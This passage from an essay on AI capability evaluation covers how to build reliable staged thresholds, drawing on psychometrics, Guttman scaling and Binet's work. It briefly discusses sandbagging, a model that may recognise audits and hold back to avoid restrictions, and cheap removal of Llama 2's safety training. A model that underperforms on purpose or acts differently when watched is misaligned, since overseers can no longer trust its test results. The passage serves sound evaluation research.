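The way researchers scored the answers also affected the rankings. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. BBQ, a test of social bias, seemed to measure the wrong thing. Its questions include who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or careless reasoning. Models' accuracy on BBQ matched their results on reasoning tests more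 closely than their results on other bias tests.

A stage should therefore require success on at least two tests of different design, such as one that a program scores and one that people judge. Evaluators should also check that systems that pass can do the real work the stage's name suggests.

### Reliability

The same system should get the same result when evaluators repeat the test. Suppose a stage requires success on at least 40 of 50 tasks:

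| System's true success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 75% | 26% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 85% | 88% |

If a test has 50 tasks and requires 80% success, a company whose system really succeeds 75% of the time has a 70% chance of passing at least once in four attempts, with new tasks each time. Publishing only the pass would mislead readers. With 500 tasks, the system's chance of passing on a single attempt would be under 1%. The rules should therefore fix the number of tasks and attempts, and the company should publish every result.

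Judges need checking too, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can make them look more reliable than they are. Two judges who each pass 90% of the work at random will agree 82% of the time. If real judges with the same pass rate agree 90% of the time, they are less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Even experts with written instructions disagree. When pairs of reviewers in Bean's team assessed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. If judges for a stage agreed no better than this, many systems near the boundary would pass or fail depending on who judged them.

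### Comparability

A stage has to mean the same thing for systems with different architectures, tools and inference budgets. Suppose a system solves a type of problem 30% of the time on a single attempt. If it can make five independent attempts and a program picks out any correct answer, its success rate rises to 83%, which is enough to meet an 80% requirement that it would fail with one attempt.

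Giving every system identical prompts and software can put a system with an unusual design at a disadvantage. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But if each developer chooses its own conditions, the richest may score highest by spending more on every answer.

A reasonable compromise is to fix the tasks, the cost limit and the amount of human help, and let developers choose prompts and tools within those limits. Evaluators can also publish a result under standard conditions, so that readers can see how much the developers' choices contributed.

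### Checking the order of the stages

A system at a later stage should also have the abilities of the earlier ones. Researchers can check this with a method that the social scientist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. In this imaginary example, five systems attempt four milestones, from easiest to hardest:

| System | Fix a described bug | Complete a day-long software task | Carry out a week-long research task | Plan and run a research project |
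|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| B | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| D | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| E | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Systems A, D and E fit the order. B and C would each fit if one of their results were different, so there are 2 exceptions in 20 entries. The coefficient of reproducibility is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90, which just meets the usual standard. This means that 90% of the results can be reconstructed from the five systems' places on the scale.

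This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the five systems broke the order. Guessing the majority result for each milestone, without knowing anything about the individual systems, would get 14 of the 20 entries right and six wrong. The order avoids four of those six errors, so a second measure, the coefficient of scalability, is 4/6, or 0.67.

*Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) describes another version of scalability, which compares the number of exceptions with the number expected by chance. The table has two exceptions, where a system fails an easier milestone but passes a harder one. If the milestones were unrelated but had the same pass rates, we would expect three exceptions, so this version gives 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. Researchers usually want a scalability of at least 0.60, so the example falls short on this definition, although it meets the threshold on the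 other.

Even the count of exceptions depends on a convention. Some statistical software compares each system's results with the pattern predicted by its number of passes. B passed one milestone, but not the easiest, so two of its results differ from the predicted pattern. C also has two such results, which brings the total to 4 exceptions and gives a reproducibility of 0.80.

The coefficient also depends on which systems are tested. Adding ten very weak systems that fail everything and ten very strong ones that pass everything would raise it from 0.90 to 0.98 without making B and C any more consistent. In Linacre's simulations, reproducibility likewise depended on how widely the test-takers differed in ability. A fair check should concentrate on systems near the boundaries and include many more than five, preferably from several companies.

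Binet and Simon similarly checked 70 children and found none who missed one level but reached a higher one. Their rule allowed one failure per level, which made such cases less likely.

If a scale fails the check, its designers can merge milestones of similar difficulty. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* does this by counting a pass on either of two similar tasks. Designers can also limit the scale to one field, or require a system to pass all earlier milestones before it can reach a stage. Under this last rule, C would be at stage 1 even though it can carry out week-long research. Evaluators would need to report that ability separately, especially if it could be dangerous.

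### When a system fails

A pass is strong evidence of an ability, as long as the system hadn't already seen the answers. A system can fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool, a small budget or a refusal to answer. It may also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. A test therefore shows the least that a system can do.

Suppose evaluators initially think a system is equally likely to have or lack an ability. If it has the ability, it will pass their test 70% of the time. If it doesn't, it will still pass 2% of the time through luck or leaked answers. After a pass, the probability that the system has the ability is 97%, but after a failure it is still 23%. If better prompts and tools raised the 70% pass rate to 95%, a failure would lower the probability to 5%.

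According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, developers try to make failures more informative by varying the prompts, repeating the tests, comparing different kinds of assessment, and checking whether refusals or sandbagging explain a low score. Evaluators could also give the model a little extra training on similar tasks. If its score jumped, the model probably already had most of the ability. Anthropic found that more time for testing helps too.

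Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 may have done in Anthropic's audits of its behaviour. In a test of ability, that awareness is a serious problem if the system holds back, for example because a high score would lead to restrictions, but it does little harm otherwise.

Binet saw a similar effect when he and a colleague asked schoolchildren to cross out certain letters in a text. Inattentive pupils did about as well as attentive ones when an experimenter was beside them, but much worse when they worked unsupervised among their classmates. The supervised test showed what the pupils could do, and a capability stage should be based on this kind of result. An employer who plans to leave a system unsupervised also needs to know what it usually does, which is what the unsupervised test showed about the pupils.

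### Setting and keeping an entry condition

Companies' safety frameworks already name dangerous capabilities in advance. A common one is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To turn such a description into an entry condition for a stage, evaluators must also decide on the tasks, pass mark, number of attempts, tools, cost limit and permitted human help before they see any results.

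The designers of a stage scale also need to decide who will judge which stage a system has reached. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) compares three options for a related scheme that sorts AI systems into tiers of access. Developers can rate themselves quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result. Legal thresholds have authority but are imprecise and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer an independent evaluation body, which would also avoid the conflict of interest that Binet and Simon saw in doctors.

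Each round of testing needs new tasks. Bean and colleagues warn that benchmark questions can end up in training data even when developers act in good faith. They cite large drops in scores when models attempted new questions similar to GSM8K's. But new tasks may be harder than the old ones, so evaluators should run some older systems on both sets. If those systems average 60% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones, the pass mark for the new tasks needs to be lower.

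Test thresholds also need a margin, because systems improve between tests. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, which means they grow 3.2-fold in six months. Suppose a company must have stronger security in place before its systems reach a horizon of 40 hours. If it tests every six months, it should act once a test shows a horizon of about 13 hours. If it tests every three months, it can wait until about 22 hours. The margin makes the company act earlier, but the stage still begins at 40 hours.

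A test result applies only to the version of the model that evaluators tested, with the tools and inference budget it had. Toh and Jain make this point about safety tests of models with downloadable weights, which anyone can modify. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Further training, new tools or a larger inference budget can also add abilities, so evaluators should retest a model after any of these changes. They should also retest it when someone finds a better way to prompt it, because the new results could show that an unchanged model belongs at a higher stage.

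### If progress is continuous

Some psychologists doubt that development has stages at all. LibreTexts' *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages* compares the stage view to the life cycle of a ladybird, with rapid changes between long periods of slow growth. On the opposing view, children's thinking improves gradually, with no natural points at which to divide it into stages.

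AI progress often looks gradual too, at least in average benchmark scores, so a stage boundary may separate two almost identical systems. Thurstone asked why testers should convert a score into an age instead of just reporting it, and one could ask the same about stages.

Evaluators should report the score, but many decisions still require a cutoff. The French schools had to place each child in either an ordinary class or a special one, even though no obvious gap in ability separated the two groups. Likewise, a company has to decide whether to strengthen its security, and a regulator has to decide whether to order an outside evaluation.

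Brainerd distinguishes three uses of the word "stage": as a metaphor, as a description of behaviour that changes with age, and as an explanation of the change. A scale for making decisions needs stages only in the descriptive sense. It doesn't have to assume that all systems at a stage work in the same way, or that anything special happens inside a system when it crosses a boundary.

The boundary is a convention, but people can choose it well by comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose leaving a dangerous system unprotected would be ten times as bad as protecting a harmless one. Protection is then worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the earlier example, a system that failed the weaker test still had a 23% chance of having the ability, so the company should protect it. After a failure on the better test, the chance was 5%, and the company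 could reasonably leave the system unprotected. But a 23% chance would be far too low for the company to announce that its system had reached the stage.
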